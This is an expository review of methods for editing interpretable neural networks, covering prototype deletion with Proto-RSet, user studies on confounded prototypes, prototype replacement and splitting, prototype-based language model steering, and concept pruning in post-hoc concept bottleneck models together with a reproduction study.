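The off-diagonal entry of 1.6 means that the two prototypes tend to match the same training images, so one can largely stand in for the other. Setting the first weight to zero without changing the second raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.0, twice the allowed increase. Raising the second weight from 1 to 1.8 to compensate reduces the increase to 1/(2 × [H⁻¹]₁₁) = 0.36, where [H⁻¹]₁₁ = 2/1.44 = 1.39. If the off-diagonal entries were 0, the second prototype could not compensate for the first.

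| | Overlap of 1.6 | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of plain zeroing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of deletion with compensation | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Other weight afterwards | 1.8 | 1 |
| Result with an allowed increase of 0.5 | Allowed | Refused |

After the first deletion, 0.14 of the allowed increase remains, and the second weight can lie anywhere between 1.43 and 2.17. That range excludes zero, so Proto-RSet would not then delete the second prototype. Deleting both would raise the training loss by 3.6, ten times as much as deleting either one. Because Proto-RSet measures every deletion against the original optimum, small losses can't add up unnoticed over a long series of edits, at least in training loss.

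A method that ignores overlap can easily delete a weight that the network needs. Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they studied. They trained a tiny network with nine weights to decide whether exactly one of two inputs was on. One earlier pruning method removed the smallest weight, and another assumed that the off-diagonal entries were zero. Each deleted a necessary weight, and retraining could not bring the error back to zero. When they used the full formula, they deleted a different weight, and the network made no errors even without retraining.

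In real networks the compensation can be large. When Donnelly and colleagues deleted one prototype from a bird classifier, the weight of another, which looked quite different, roughly doubled. In another case, deleting a prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of another prototype of that species from 5.0 to 9.0. An editor should therefore check which prototypes gained weight after a deletion. If two prototypes match the same coloured square, deleting one has little effect on accuracy because the other compensates, and the network may rely on the square as much as before.

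### Random deletions

Donnelly and colleagues first deleted up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Test accuracy held steady or rose slightly throughout. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes per network, on top of training, and each deletion then took a few seconds at most.

Deleting the prototypes outright and refitting all the other final-layer weights also preserved accuracy. Proto-RSet is therefore faster than careful refitting and warns the user about deletions the model can't bear, but it doesn't produce a more accurate network. Random deletion is a fairly mild test, since these networks had at least eight prototypes per class and a random choice seldom removes most of what one class depends on. People looking for a particular fault may well delete several related prototypes at once.

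### A study with lay users

For a test with real users, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. The validation and test photographs had no squares. From the networks they trained, they picked the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign that it relied on the squares. It had 1,509 prototypes, and they judged 27 of them to be clearly confounded.

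The researchers recruited people through a crowdsourcing website and asked them to delete every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. They rejected 20 of the 51 who finished, either for finding no more than two of the 27 confounded prototypes or for deleting more than two prototypes that came from images without a square. On average, the other 31 each deleted 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes.

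That is three times as many as the researchers had listed. Some of the extra deletions were probably justified, because the researchers meant the list as a minimum, but others were mistakes. The screening caught mistakes only on images without squares, so a user could delete any number of harmless prototypes from the first 100 species and still pass.

The researchers then applied four methods to each user's choices. The table gives the average computing time and the average change in accuracy on the validation images, with standard deviations.

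| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Zeroing the weights | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Zeroing, then retraining the final layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Compensation clearly matters, since plain zeroing lost 6.4 points and Proto-RSet lost only 0.5. ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network with a penalty for using rejected patches again, had the best average, a gain of 0.8 points, but its results varied so much between users that this gain is indistinguishable from zero. For some users it produced a much worse network.

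Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug. A closer rival was zeroing the weights on deleted prototypes and then retraining, which reached almost the same accuracy but took four times as long to compute as Proto-RSet. The timing favoured the rivals, because it covered a single pass for them but all of the user's updates for Proto-RSet. However, this form of retraining only penalises the weights on deleted prototypes and does not hold them at zero, so in the tests with random deletions those prototypes regained some of their influence.

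None of the four methods clearly improved accuracy on photographs without squares, even though the researchers chose a network that the squares seemed to have harmed. Like any refit of the final layer, Proto-RSet can't add a bird feature that the network never learned. It also chooses the new weights by their loss on the confounded training images. The study is good evidence that people without training can remove confounded prototypes quickly and with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the resulting classifier works better.

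Donnelly and colleagues also counted the confounded prototypes that remained, using the choices of one participant who had found all 27. After ProtoPDebug, 21 prototypes still focused mainly on a square, or 6.3% of those in use. After Proto-RSet, 7 did, or 0.5%, and the participant had not deleted any of them. The percentages exaggerate the difference because, judging by these figures, ProtoPDebug's network used only about 330 prototypes and Proto-RSet's about 1,400.

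### A refused deletion

Proto-RSet blocked one of ten deletions that Donnelly and colleagues attempted in a classifier of skin lesions. The classifier had 21 prototypes and was trained on HAM10000, a collection of photographs in seven categories, some benign and some malignant. The researchers, who describe their own editing as non-expert, picked out ten prototypes that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Deleting the nine that Proto-RSet allowed left 12 prototypes and raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%.

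To test the warning, they deleted the tenth prototype anyway, recomputed the ellipsoid for the altered network and repeated the other nine deletions. Accuracy fell to 57.9%. Without the warning, a user could have caused the same drop, because the tenth deletion looked no different from the other nine.

The refusal shows that the network depended on this prototype, but the prototype may not have been a valid reason for a diagnosis. A strong confound would produce the same refusal, and the same fall in accuracy if the test photographs shared it. When both prototypes of a class match the same coloured square, as in one of Bontempelli and colleagues' networks, Proto-RSet might let a user delete one but would probably refuse to delete both. Donnelly and colleagues partly allowed for this in their user study by raising the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss, reasoning that loss on confounded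 training data is a less accurate guide to performance.

If Proto-RSet rejects a deletion, the user can ask for more prototypes. Proto-RSet picks random patches from the training images, adds their embeddings to the existing prototypes, recomputes the ellipsoid and reapplies the user's earlier deletions. In the skin lesion case, the researchers added 25 patches, which gave 46 candidates. Nine of the new ones showed mostly background. The researchers deleted those nine and all ten original targets, including the one they could not delete before. The 27 remaining prototypes gave the same test accuracy as the original network, 70.4%.

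The formula for the effect of a deletion explains why this worked. Some of the new patches presumably matched the same images as the refused prototype, so their weights could rise to compensate for its removal. In the two-prototype example, this corresponds to raising the overlap from 0 to 1.6. The added patches also need inspection, since more than a third were unsuitable here. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, consider the reliance on random patches a limitation of Proto-RSet. A random patch may also carry the old confound in a less visible form, and unchanged accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal it.

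### Harm to small groups

The limit applies to the average loss over all training images, so the loss for a small group can rise sharply while the average stays within the limit. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.30 and the limit is 0.33. If a group makes up 2% of the images and accounts for the whole increase, its own average loss can rise by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. If the model gave the correct class of an image in that group a probability of 0.80, a rise of 1.5 in the image's loss would lower that probability to 0.18. Donnelly and colleagues report no results for subgroups, in the user study or for skin lesions, so nobody knows whether this happened. Performance on one of the rarer cancers could have fallen despite the overall gain of 0.6 points on skin lesions.

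Research on simpler models suggests that the concern is realistic. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, studied scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points, as in a medical checklist. One task was to predict which credit card customers would default. Among models within 1% of the best training accuracy, the most extreme in one direction predicted default for women 16 percentage points more often than for men. The most extreme in the other direction predicted it 6 points less often. (These are averages over five samples of 500 customers, and they vary a good deal between samples.)

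Langlade and colleagues also found that limiting the number of non-zero weights narrows the range and can put one group at a disadvantage in every remaining model. With at most nine non-zero weights and a somewhat looser limit on accuracy, even the model most favourable to women predicted default for them slightly more often than for men, on average. Each deletion sets another weight to zero, so a user who deletes many prototypes may be left with only final layers that serve one group worse, even if each deletion stays well within the accuracy limit.

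*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model picked at random from a Rashomon set is much less fair than the fairest one in it, so anyone who wants a fair model has to search for it deliberately. Proto-RSet could in principle support such a search, because it describes a whole set of final layers. It could also apply a separate loss limit to each group, although the formula would then need its first-order term back, since w* does not minimise any single group's loss. Both uses would require a group label for each image.

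Enouen and Galhotra measured how deletion affects the worst-served group in two other kinds of network, PIP-Net and a Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model (whose components are named concepts). Six people removed components that looked confounded, and the researchers did not refit the networks or compensate in any other way. They tested the networks on the waterbird photographs and MetaShift, another image collection with known confounds.

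| Network and data | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, waterbirds | 92.3 → 92.6 | 71.9 → 74.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 80.9 → 81.4 | 52.4 → 55.0 |
| Post-hoc model, waterbirds | 63.5 → 61.2 | 25.8 → 13.9 |
| Post-hoc model, MetaShift | 92.9 → 89.0 | 84.5 → 73.9 |

In the Post-hoc model, worst-group accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points while the average fell by 2 to 4, so a check on the average would have missed most of the damage. Worst-group accuracy after deletion varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of 15 to 16 points, so the exact figures are unreliable. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the two models responded differently because of their number of components. PIP-Net had 100 to 200, while the Post-hoc model had 10 to 30 and relied largely on the confound instead of the useful components. That fits the formula for the damage a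 deletion does, which is high when little else in the network overlaps with the deleted component.

The guarantee also doesn't cover shifted data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if K of n training examples change, every model in the old Rashomon set also belongs to the new one, provided that the limit rises by an amount proportional to K/n. This result is reassuring when a handful of photographs are mislabelled, but it offers little assurance for a new hospital or camera, where every image changes.

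### An approximate limit and a fixed backbone

The ellipsoid is itself an approximation. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) point out that this kind of ellipsoid is exact for some models trained on squared error but only a local approximation for the logistic loss that classifiers normally use. They use it to advise people who have been refused a loan on changes that would satisfy every near-optimal model.

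Deleting a prototype with a large weight is a large change, so the second-order formula can underestimate its effect on the loss. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.98, and a deletion removes all the evidence, so that the probability falls to 0.5. The image's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.69, but the formula predicts only 0.23. Such extreme cases are less common because other prototypes compensate, and errors on different images may partly cancel out, but the guarantee applies only to the approximate loss. Measuring the true training loss of the edited network would take little extra computation, since the similarities to the prototypes are already known.

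Because the backbone is fixed, a refusal means only that no acceptable final layer exists for the current prototypes. A network with different features might do well without the prototype the user wants to delete. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that varying only the final layer "probes only a small part of the model space". Their method trains several models at once on a shared frozen backbone, with small trainable modules inserted for each model. The training loss favours models that assign different concept scores to the same image. The user then chooses among a few models that reach their predictions differently.

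Feng and colleagues also check the loss limit on validation data instead of training data, which guards against models that have merely memorised their training examples. Proto-RSet could adopt this check without losing its speed. The check would help most where the validation images lack the confound, as in the study with coloured squares. But validation images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same confounds.

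## What changes when a component is replaced instead of deleted?

Replacing a prototype requires a person to supply something better, whereas deleting it only requires them to recognise that it is wrong. Proto-RSet avoids the extra requirement by drawing random patches from the training images as replacements, but someone who rejects a prototype often has an idea of what should replace it.

When a user offers a sentence or an image patch as a replacement, the network uses only the vector that the feature extractor computes from it. That vector is useful only if it lies close to many inputs of the right class and far from the others, and if the final layer gives it a suitable weight. It may also represent something other than what the user meant. For example, a sentence chosen to represent rude service may get nearly the same vector as any short, negative review. A badly chosen replacement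 can therefore add misleading evidence.

An early system, ProSeNet, classifies sequences such as sentences by comparing them with stored examples. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) reports that updating these examples with feedback from a user study made the network easier to interpret without reducing its performance. Later work often reports the same result, but unchanged accuracy can have several causes.

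### Hard and soft replacement

Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, built iProto-Trex, a text classifier with ten prototypes between a pre-trained language model and the final layer. In the version that works on whole sentences, the language model turns a review into one vector, and the classifier computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each prototype. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction. As in ProtoPNet, each prototype contributes its similarity times its final-layer weight to a prediction, and projection ties each prototype to a real training example, here a text that the user can read.

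Users who know what they want can remove, add or replace a prototype, and the system then refits the final layer. Users who dislike a prototype but don't know what they want instead can fine-tune it or re-initialise it, in which case training finds a new one while the prototypes they like stay frozen. Users can also shorten a long prototype to its essentials. By default, the shortened text must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

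Hard replacement puts the vector of the user's sentence directly in place of the old prototype. Soft replacement adds a term to the training loss that pulls the old prototype towards the user's sentence, and the user sets a certainty value c between 0 and 1 to limit the pull. As Friedrich and colleagues describe it, the term behaves like

L_interact = λ max(0, c − sim(p_old, p_new))

where λ sets its strength. (Their printed formula contains max(sim, c) instead. Minimising that would push the prototype away from the suggestion, so it is probably a slip.) If the old prototype and the user's sentence have a similarity of 0.7, the term has no effect at c = 0.5. At c = 0.9 it pulls them together until their similarity reaches 0.9, and at c = 1 until they point in the same direction.

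### Replacing one prototype on Yelp

Friedrich and colleagues tried these edits on a classifier of Yelp restaurant reviews. One prototype was a long complaint about customer service and safety features, and the user wanted to replace it with "They offer a bad service."

| Edit | Accuracy (%) | Prototype after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64 | Complaint about service and safety |
| Refitting only | 93.64 | Complaint about service and safety |
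| Removal | 93.61 | – |
| Addition | 93.79 | Original kept, user's sentence added |
| Hard replacement | 93.78 | "They offer a bad service" |
| Re-initialisation | 93.80 | Complaint about a delivery service |
| Fine-tuning | 93.81 | Complaint about a delivery service |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.5 | 93.81 | Complaint about a delivery service |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.9 | 93.79 | Complaint about food, service and entertainment |
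| Soft replacement, c = 1 | 93.79 | "They offer a bad service" |

At c = 0.5, the user's suggestion had no effect. Any two clearly negative prototypes already have a similarity above 0.5, so the extra loss was zero from the start, and training produced the same delivery complaint as it did without a suggestion. Friedrich and colleagues count this as a strength, because the classifier isn't forced to adopt feedback that the user is unsure of. But a user can't know in advance that 0.5 will have no effect, since that depends on how close together the language model places negative reviews.

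Accuracy varied by only 0.2 percentage points across all the edits, about as much as it varies between training runs, so replacement appears to have little effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 93.61% when the prototype was removed without a replacement, which suggests that the other prototypes could compensate for its loss and that the original was redundant. Friedrich and colleagues call it "redundant" in one place and "influential" in another. Both descriptions can be right, since a prototype may contribute a great deal until the model is refitted and the others make up for its absence.

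Another example from the paper shows this compensation. For a review that called the staff available but limited in knowledge, the leading prototype contributed 4.01 before the edit, and the next two contributed 1.00 and 0.73. After the edit, the user's sentence, "They offer a bad service", was at the top of the explanation but contributed only 1.63. The next two prototypes had risen to 1.58 and 1.08 because their weights had grown by about a half. The user's sentence therefore supplied 38% of the evidence from the top three prototypes, compared with 70% for the previous leading prototype.

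Pruning changed the explanations even more, although accuracy stayed at 93.64%. For one review that praised food and service, the leading prototype, which had contributed 4.20, dropped out of the top four. Another prototype became the leading one when its contribution rose from 2.55 to 4.22.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the predictions stayed the same either. With two equally common classes, classifiers that are 93.64% and 93.78% accurate could disagree on as few as 0.1% of reviews, or on as many as 12.6% if they never make the same mistake. Friedrich and colleagues don't report how many reviews changed label. They also edited a toxic-comment detector, and again report only the overall accuracy, which rose from 73.19% to 73.36%. Without FPED and FNED, readers can't tell whether the new prototypes changed how the detector treats comments that mention different groups.

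### Removing the prototype that matters most

A second experiment by Friedrich and colleagues gives the opposite impression. For each film review, they removed the prototype that contributed most to the prediction. Accuracy fell from 80.05% to 69.66% in a classifier built on the language model SBERT. In one built on GPT-2, it fell from 84.57% to 49.91%, which is no better than guessing.

This test is much harsher than an ordinary edit. For each review, it removes whichever prototype the prediction depends on most, without refitting the model to let the other prototypes compensate. The result is good evidence that the predictions depend on the displayed prototypes, but it doesn't show how much a permanent edit to one prototype would reduce performance.

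A training step called projection is a better test of replacement. It replaces all ten learned prototypes at once with the nearest training texts, and the final layer is then refit. In a classifier built on the language model CLIP, projection lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 87.2% on Yelp, from 73.6% to 63.5% on film reviews and from 80.7% to 67.8% on toxic comments. Accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points even though the replacements were the closest real texts available. Replacing only one redundant prototype of the ten may not lower accuracy.

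### R3: replacement guided by ratings

Nobody wants to pick 2,000 better prototypes for a bird classifier by hand. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, a method they call R3, trained a second network to predict which prototypes people would prefer. Crowdworkers rated ProtoPNet heat maps from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird. Li and colleagues turned 500 ratings into 49,000 comparisons and trained a reward model, which gives each heat map a score r, to predict the winner of each:

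P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The reward model picked the winner in 90% of held-out comparisons, though the researchers had made the task easier by leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings.

R3 then replaces each prototype that has a very low average reward. It draws random patches from training images of the same species until one exceeds an acceptance threshold and doesn't duplicate an existing prototype. It gradually moves mediocre prototypes towards patches in images where their reward is high. Finally, it retrains the network with the original ProtoPNet loss. In a network with a VGG-19 feature extractor, R3 replaced 384 of the 2,000 prototypes and adjusted 644. The table shows the accuracy of networks with ten prototypes per species.

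| Feature extractor | Original (%) | Prototypes changed (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.58 | 50.41 | 79.60 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.73 | 58.11 | 80.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.52 | 56.36 | 80.25 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.64 | 54.67 | 80.42 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.75 | 62.75 | 79.48 |

The new prototypes were better by human standards, but accuracy fell by 17 to 27 points until the rest of the network had adapted to them. Retraining raised four of the five networks above their original accuracy and left DenseNet-161 slightly below it. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no lasting trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They may be right, but they didn't give a comparison network the same extra training with its old prototypes, so some of the gain may come from training longer.

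On average, the share of the strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 86% with the new prototypes and was 87% after retraining, so retraining did not shift the activation back to the background. This is more convincing evidence than the rise in average reward, because R3 used the reward model to choose the prototypes.

However, retraining can't be relied on to repair the damage from replacements chosen poorly because of bad feedback. Before editing, all the networks combined had an accuracy of 82.92%. After editing and full retraining, the combination reached only 77.69% when the reward model was trained on 100 ratings, and 80.15% with 200. It exceeded the original accuracy with 300 ratings (83.06%) and 500 ratings (84.37%).

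Even a good reward model scores only one image at a time, so it misses a prototype that matches a head in one photograph and a wing in another. Several prototypes also ended up on the same part of the bird. Li and colleagues add that raters may penalise textures or contrasts that look odd but help tell species apart.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

Deleting a prototype that responds to both heads and wings would discard two useful parts. *YoursProtoP*, a method for PIP-Net described in *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), lets the user split the prototype instead. The user sees the patches that match it best and sorts them into concept A, concept B and "something else". The system then duplicates the prototype and trains only the two copies.

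For a patch of A or B, the loss is −log(p), where p is the activation of the first copy for A and of the second copy for B. The activations at each patch sum to one across all prototypes, so raising one copy's activation tends to lower the other's. For patches that belong to neither concept, the loss penalises a copy only if its activation exceeds about 0.1. The final-layer weights of the two copies then get new starting values and one pass of fine-tuning.

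Michalski and colleagues tested this with 54 people, 18 each for photographs of birds, cars and pets. Each group saw the ten prototypes that an automatic search had ranked as most mixed.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| New prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on the sorting | 89% | 87% | 50% |

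Each participant spent six to ten minutes on the work. Their judgements may be somewhat generous, because they were told which set of patches came from their own sorting before they were asked which set was more consistent. The low agreement on pets is the best argument for adapting prototypes to each user, but Michalski and colleagues suspect that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which a single split can't separate.

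On birds, accuracy was 84.3% both before and after ten splits, but the automatic search chose those splits, and the researchers don't report the accuracy of the networks that users edited. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial images in which every body part is known exactly, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, while the first few splits improved the prototypes most. Ten splits may be too few to measurably reduce accuracy in a network with hundreds of prototypes.

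### Relabelling a prototype

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, give every prototype both an image and a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" or "digit 8". The network cuts a photograph into parts and computes the probability that each part matches each prototype. Each part inherits the prototypes' concepts in proportion to these probabilities, and the network uses only the concepts to make its final prediction. If a prototype's image is fine but its concepts are wrong, users can change the concepts. They can also remove the prototype or add a new image.

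Suppose a part shows the digit 3. The network assigns a probability of 0.6 to a prototype that shows a 3 but is labelled "1", 0.3 to a correctly labelled 3, and 0.1 to an 8. The probability of "3" is therefore 0.3, and that of "1" is 0.6. If the user removes the mislabelled prototype, the other two share its probability in proportion, and "3" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the user corrects the label instead, "3" rises to 0.9. Relabelling keeps the visual evidence that removal discards, and neither edit requires refitting.

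To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 30% of the 3s and 4s mislabelled as 1s and 8s. On correctly labelled test images, removing the wrong prototypes raised the accuracy of the concepts from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The advantage of relabelling is within the variation between training runs. Neither edit reached the 99.2% of a network trained on correct labels.

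These gains are real improvements in behaviour, whereas accuracy on Yelp stayed flat. However, the test was easy because the researchers had planted the errors and anyone can tell a 3 from a 1. By contrast, their bird classifier had 350 prototypes, many of which would take an expert to check. They didn't measure the effect of adding prototypes.

When concepts are linked through prototypes, a user who corrects one concept for a single image can also change others, because the network can rule out every prototype that contradicts the correction. This helped with images of birds, whose features tend to occur together, but with faces it did worse than correcting each concept separately. Colamonaco and colleagues warn that the changes to other concepts may be wrong. They report only overall accuracy, although their face classifier predicts whether someone is "young", "attractive" or "male", and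 its errors could easily differ between groups.

### PRISM: editing prototypes while a language model runs

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present PRISM, a design in which most of each prediction passes through prototypes. The network's last layers produce a vector z, which PRISM splits into a few active prototypes p_i with strengths a_i and a remainder r:

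z = r + Σ a_i p_i

The output table W turns z into a score for every token, so the scores split up in the same way:

Wz = Wr + Σ a_i W p_i

Each prototype has a fixed list, W p_i, that shows which tokens it supports. For example, one prototype favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", and is active in phrases such as "build a sense of". An editor can read this list, then strengthen or weaken the prototype while the model runs. The edit leaves the weights unchanged, so it is easy to undo.

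The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, with at most 32 active for each token. When trained on one corpus, it matched an ordinary model of the same size, averaging 48.95% over seven tests against 48.89%. On another corpus, it scored 47.32% against the ordinary model's 49.67%. The prototypes work best if the model has them from the start. When Ley and colleagues added them to a small model they had already trained, the prototypes lay much farther from real training contexts.

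For corrections, the model stayed frozen and a small controller, trained for each test, adjusted the scores of the possible answers according to the active prototypes. For example, on a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the controller weakened a prototype for colour and light and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer from "white light" to "heat". On four multiple-choice tests, the controllers raised accuracy by an average of 2.72 points, compared with 0.32 for controllers that used sparse features.

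More than half of that gain came from ARC Easy, where the score rose by 6.39 points; scores on the other three tests rose by 1.5 points on average. The average excludes tests with only two possible answers, on which neither kind of controller helped consistently. The controllers learn from labelled questions, and a person can inspect the corrections afterwards but doesn't choose them.

Suppression is closer to an editor's deletion. Ley and colleagues used a keyword filter to find 86 prototypes that raise the scores of sexual words, about 0.5% of all prototypes, and added −5 times their contributions to the token scores. Adding −1 times an active prototype's contribution would delete it. Adding −5 times leaves −4 times the original contribution, so the prototype now strongly lowers the scores of the words it used to raise.

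A second language model rated the sexual content of 50,000 pairs of texts on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154 with the edit. Text quality, rated on a similar scale, barely changed (1.010 against 1.003). In the 555 pairs where the unedited model had scored 2, the average fell to 0.144, but some of that drop would have occurred even if the unedited model had tried again.

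The effect on sexual content is large, and the quality scores rule out a general collapse of the text, but they are weaker evidence that the model kept its other abilities. The filter selected prototypes by their words, not by the contexts where they are active, so some of the 86 may also support text about medicine or sex education. A model that avoids those subjects could still score well for quality.

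The editor also cannot change the remainder r. In a small PRISM model trained on children's stories, removing r raised the prediction loss by about 0.6, and removing the prototypes raised it by about 8. Most of the prediction therefore passes through the prototypes, but r still carries some information. The sexual content that survived suppression may have come through r or through prototypes that the filter missed.

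## Does pruning named concepts help when the data shift?

Someone editing prototypes has to work out what each one shows before judging it. Concept bottleneck models avoid that step because their components have names from the start. In these models, as *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes them, detectors estimate whether each named concept is present in the input, and a front-end model computes the label from those estimates alone. For example, a melanoma classifier might look for dots and streaks on the skin, and a clinician can then check whether streaks raise the predicted risk, as they should.

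The original design, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), learns its concepts from annotated training images, so a task with 100 concepts needs 100 extra labels per image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid most of this labeling with a "post-hoc" version, which adds named concepts to an already trained network.

### Adding names to a trained network

The feature extractor stays frozen and turns an image x into a vector f(x). For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of vectors. The vector c_i perpendicular to that boundary represents concept i, and the concept's score for a new image is

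s_i = f(x)·c_i / ‖c_i‖²

Where no such images exist, CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, can supply c_i from the concept's name.

A linear layer then computes the class scores from the concept scores. A penalty during training pushes many of its weights to zero, so that people can read the rest. This costs accuracy if the concepts are too few. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. An optional residual path brought it back to 68.0%:

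class score = Σ w_i s_i + v·f(x)

Training fits v after fixing the concept weights, and v can use anything in f(x), named or not.

Pruning deletes a concept, usually for one class only, but leaves v unchanged. If a dog in the picture adds 1.0 to the "table" score through the concept "dog" and 0.4 through the residual path, pruning "dog" removes only the 1.0. Other concepts, such as "animal", can also carry some of the same information.

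### Pruning a known confound

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tested pruning on ten scenarios from MetaShift, each with five classes. In each scenario, one class always appears with one object in training and another in testing, such as beds with cats and then beds with dogs. They pruned the training object's concept from that class. In a second version, they also rescaled the class's remaining positive weights to keep the total the same as before pruning.

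| Model | Unedited (%) | Pruned (%) | Pruned and rescaled (%) | Fine-tuned on test-type images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual path | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| With residual path | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

The residual path reduced the benefit, as expected. Most of the gain came from rescaling. To see why, suppose "bed" has weights of 2 for "cat", 0.5 for "pillow" and 0.5 for "blanket". Pruning "cat" reduces the total from 3 to 1, so rescaling triples the other two weights. In both photographs below, the strongest other class scores 1.0.

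| Photograph (cat, pillow, blanket scores) | Original "bed" score | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with a dog (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.7, right | 0.7, wrong | 2.1, right |
| Keyboard by a cushion (0, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.35, right | 0.35, right | 1.05, wrong |

Rescaling rescues the bed but also makes the model call a keyboard a bed. Accuracy on the bed class alone would miss this second effect, and the MetaShift figures do seem to cover only the affected class. (Almost all of the results by scenario are multiples of 2%, which fits a single class with 50 test images.)

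### Thirty people, nine scenarios

In practice nobody tells the editor which concept is the confound, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to edit models for nine scenarios, 270 edits in all. In each scenario, one class always appeared with a confound in training, such as keyboards with cats, and never in testing. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and chose which to prune. They saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average they pruned 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

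The study compared their choices with pruning the same number of the ten concepts at random, and with a greedy search that used test data to find the most helpful concept to prune at each step. The last column shows the average of the published results for each scenario.

| Edit | Affected class, no residual (%) | Affected class, with residual (%) | All five classes, no residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
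| None | 62.0 | 64.2 | 80.3 |
| Random pruning | 60.4 | 62.2 | 79.9 |
| User pruning | 71.9 | 73.6 | 82.2 |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0 | 76.6 | 82.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4 | 85.6 | 79.9 |

Without the residual path, users achieved about 80% of the greedy search's gain on the affected class and about half of fine-tuning's. The random control shows that the gain came from the users' choices and not from having fewer concepts. Each of the 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight did so in every scenario.

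Pruning compares better with fine-tuning when accuracy is measured over all five classes. Half a minute of user pruning raised overall accuracy by about two points, while fine-tuning lowered it slightly. A ten-point gain in one class of five should raise overall accuracy by two points, so the other four classes lost almost nothing from pruning. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on those four by an average of five to six points each.

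The gains were uneven. Accuracy on keyboards, which had appeared with cats, rose from 52% to 79%, but accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 42% to 46%. Gains were generally larger when the confound was an animal or snow than when it was a lamp, a clock or a tomato. One possible reason is that a cat is obviously irrelevant to a keyboard, whereas a fireplace may look like a reasonable clue to a living room and so to a television.

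### A reproduction that found no benefit

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) repeated both experiments and generally reproduced the claims about accuracy before editing, but not the benefit of editing. Pruning a known confound changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and rescaling gave no further improvement. In the paper's user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% after user pruning, 74.1% after random pruning and 74.7% after greedy pruning.

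Judging from the starting figures, accuracy seems to have been measured over all five classes, which makes a gain in one class look five times smaller. That could hide part of a benefit, but it can't turn a gain into a nine-point loss. Poor choices by the participants can't be the main cause either, because the greedy search had access to test data and still lost 7.5 points, so the models themselves must have differed in some way.

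It is hard to say what explains any difference between the original results and the reproduction. Midavaine and colleagues mention missing details and code. For the known-confound experiment, the original paper names ResNet50 as the feature extractor in the main text but ResNet18 in the appendix, and it gives both 50 and 100 as the number of training images per class. The reproduction's code, which dgcnz posted as *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, runs six scenarios with one random seed. The user-study data are not public for privacy reasons. Yuksekgonul and colleagues link to the reproduction from their code page and recommend it.

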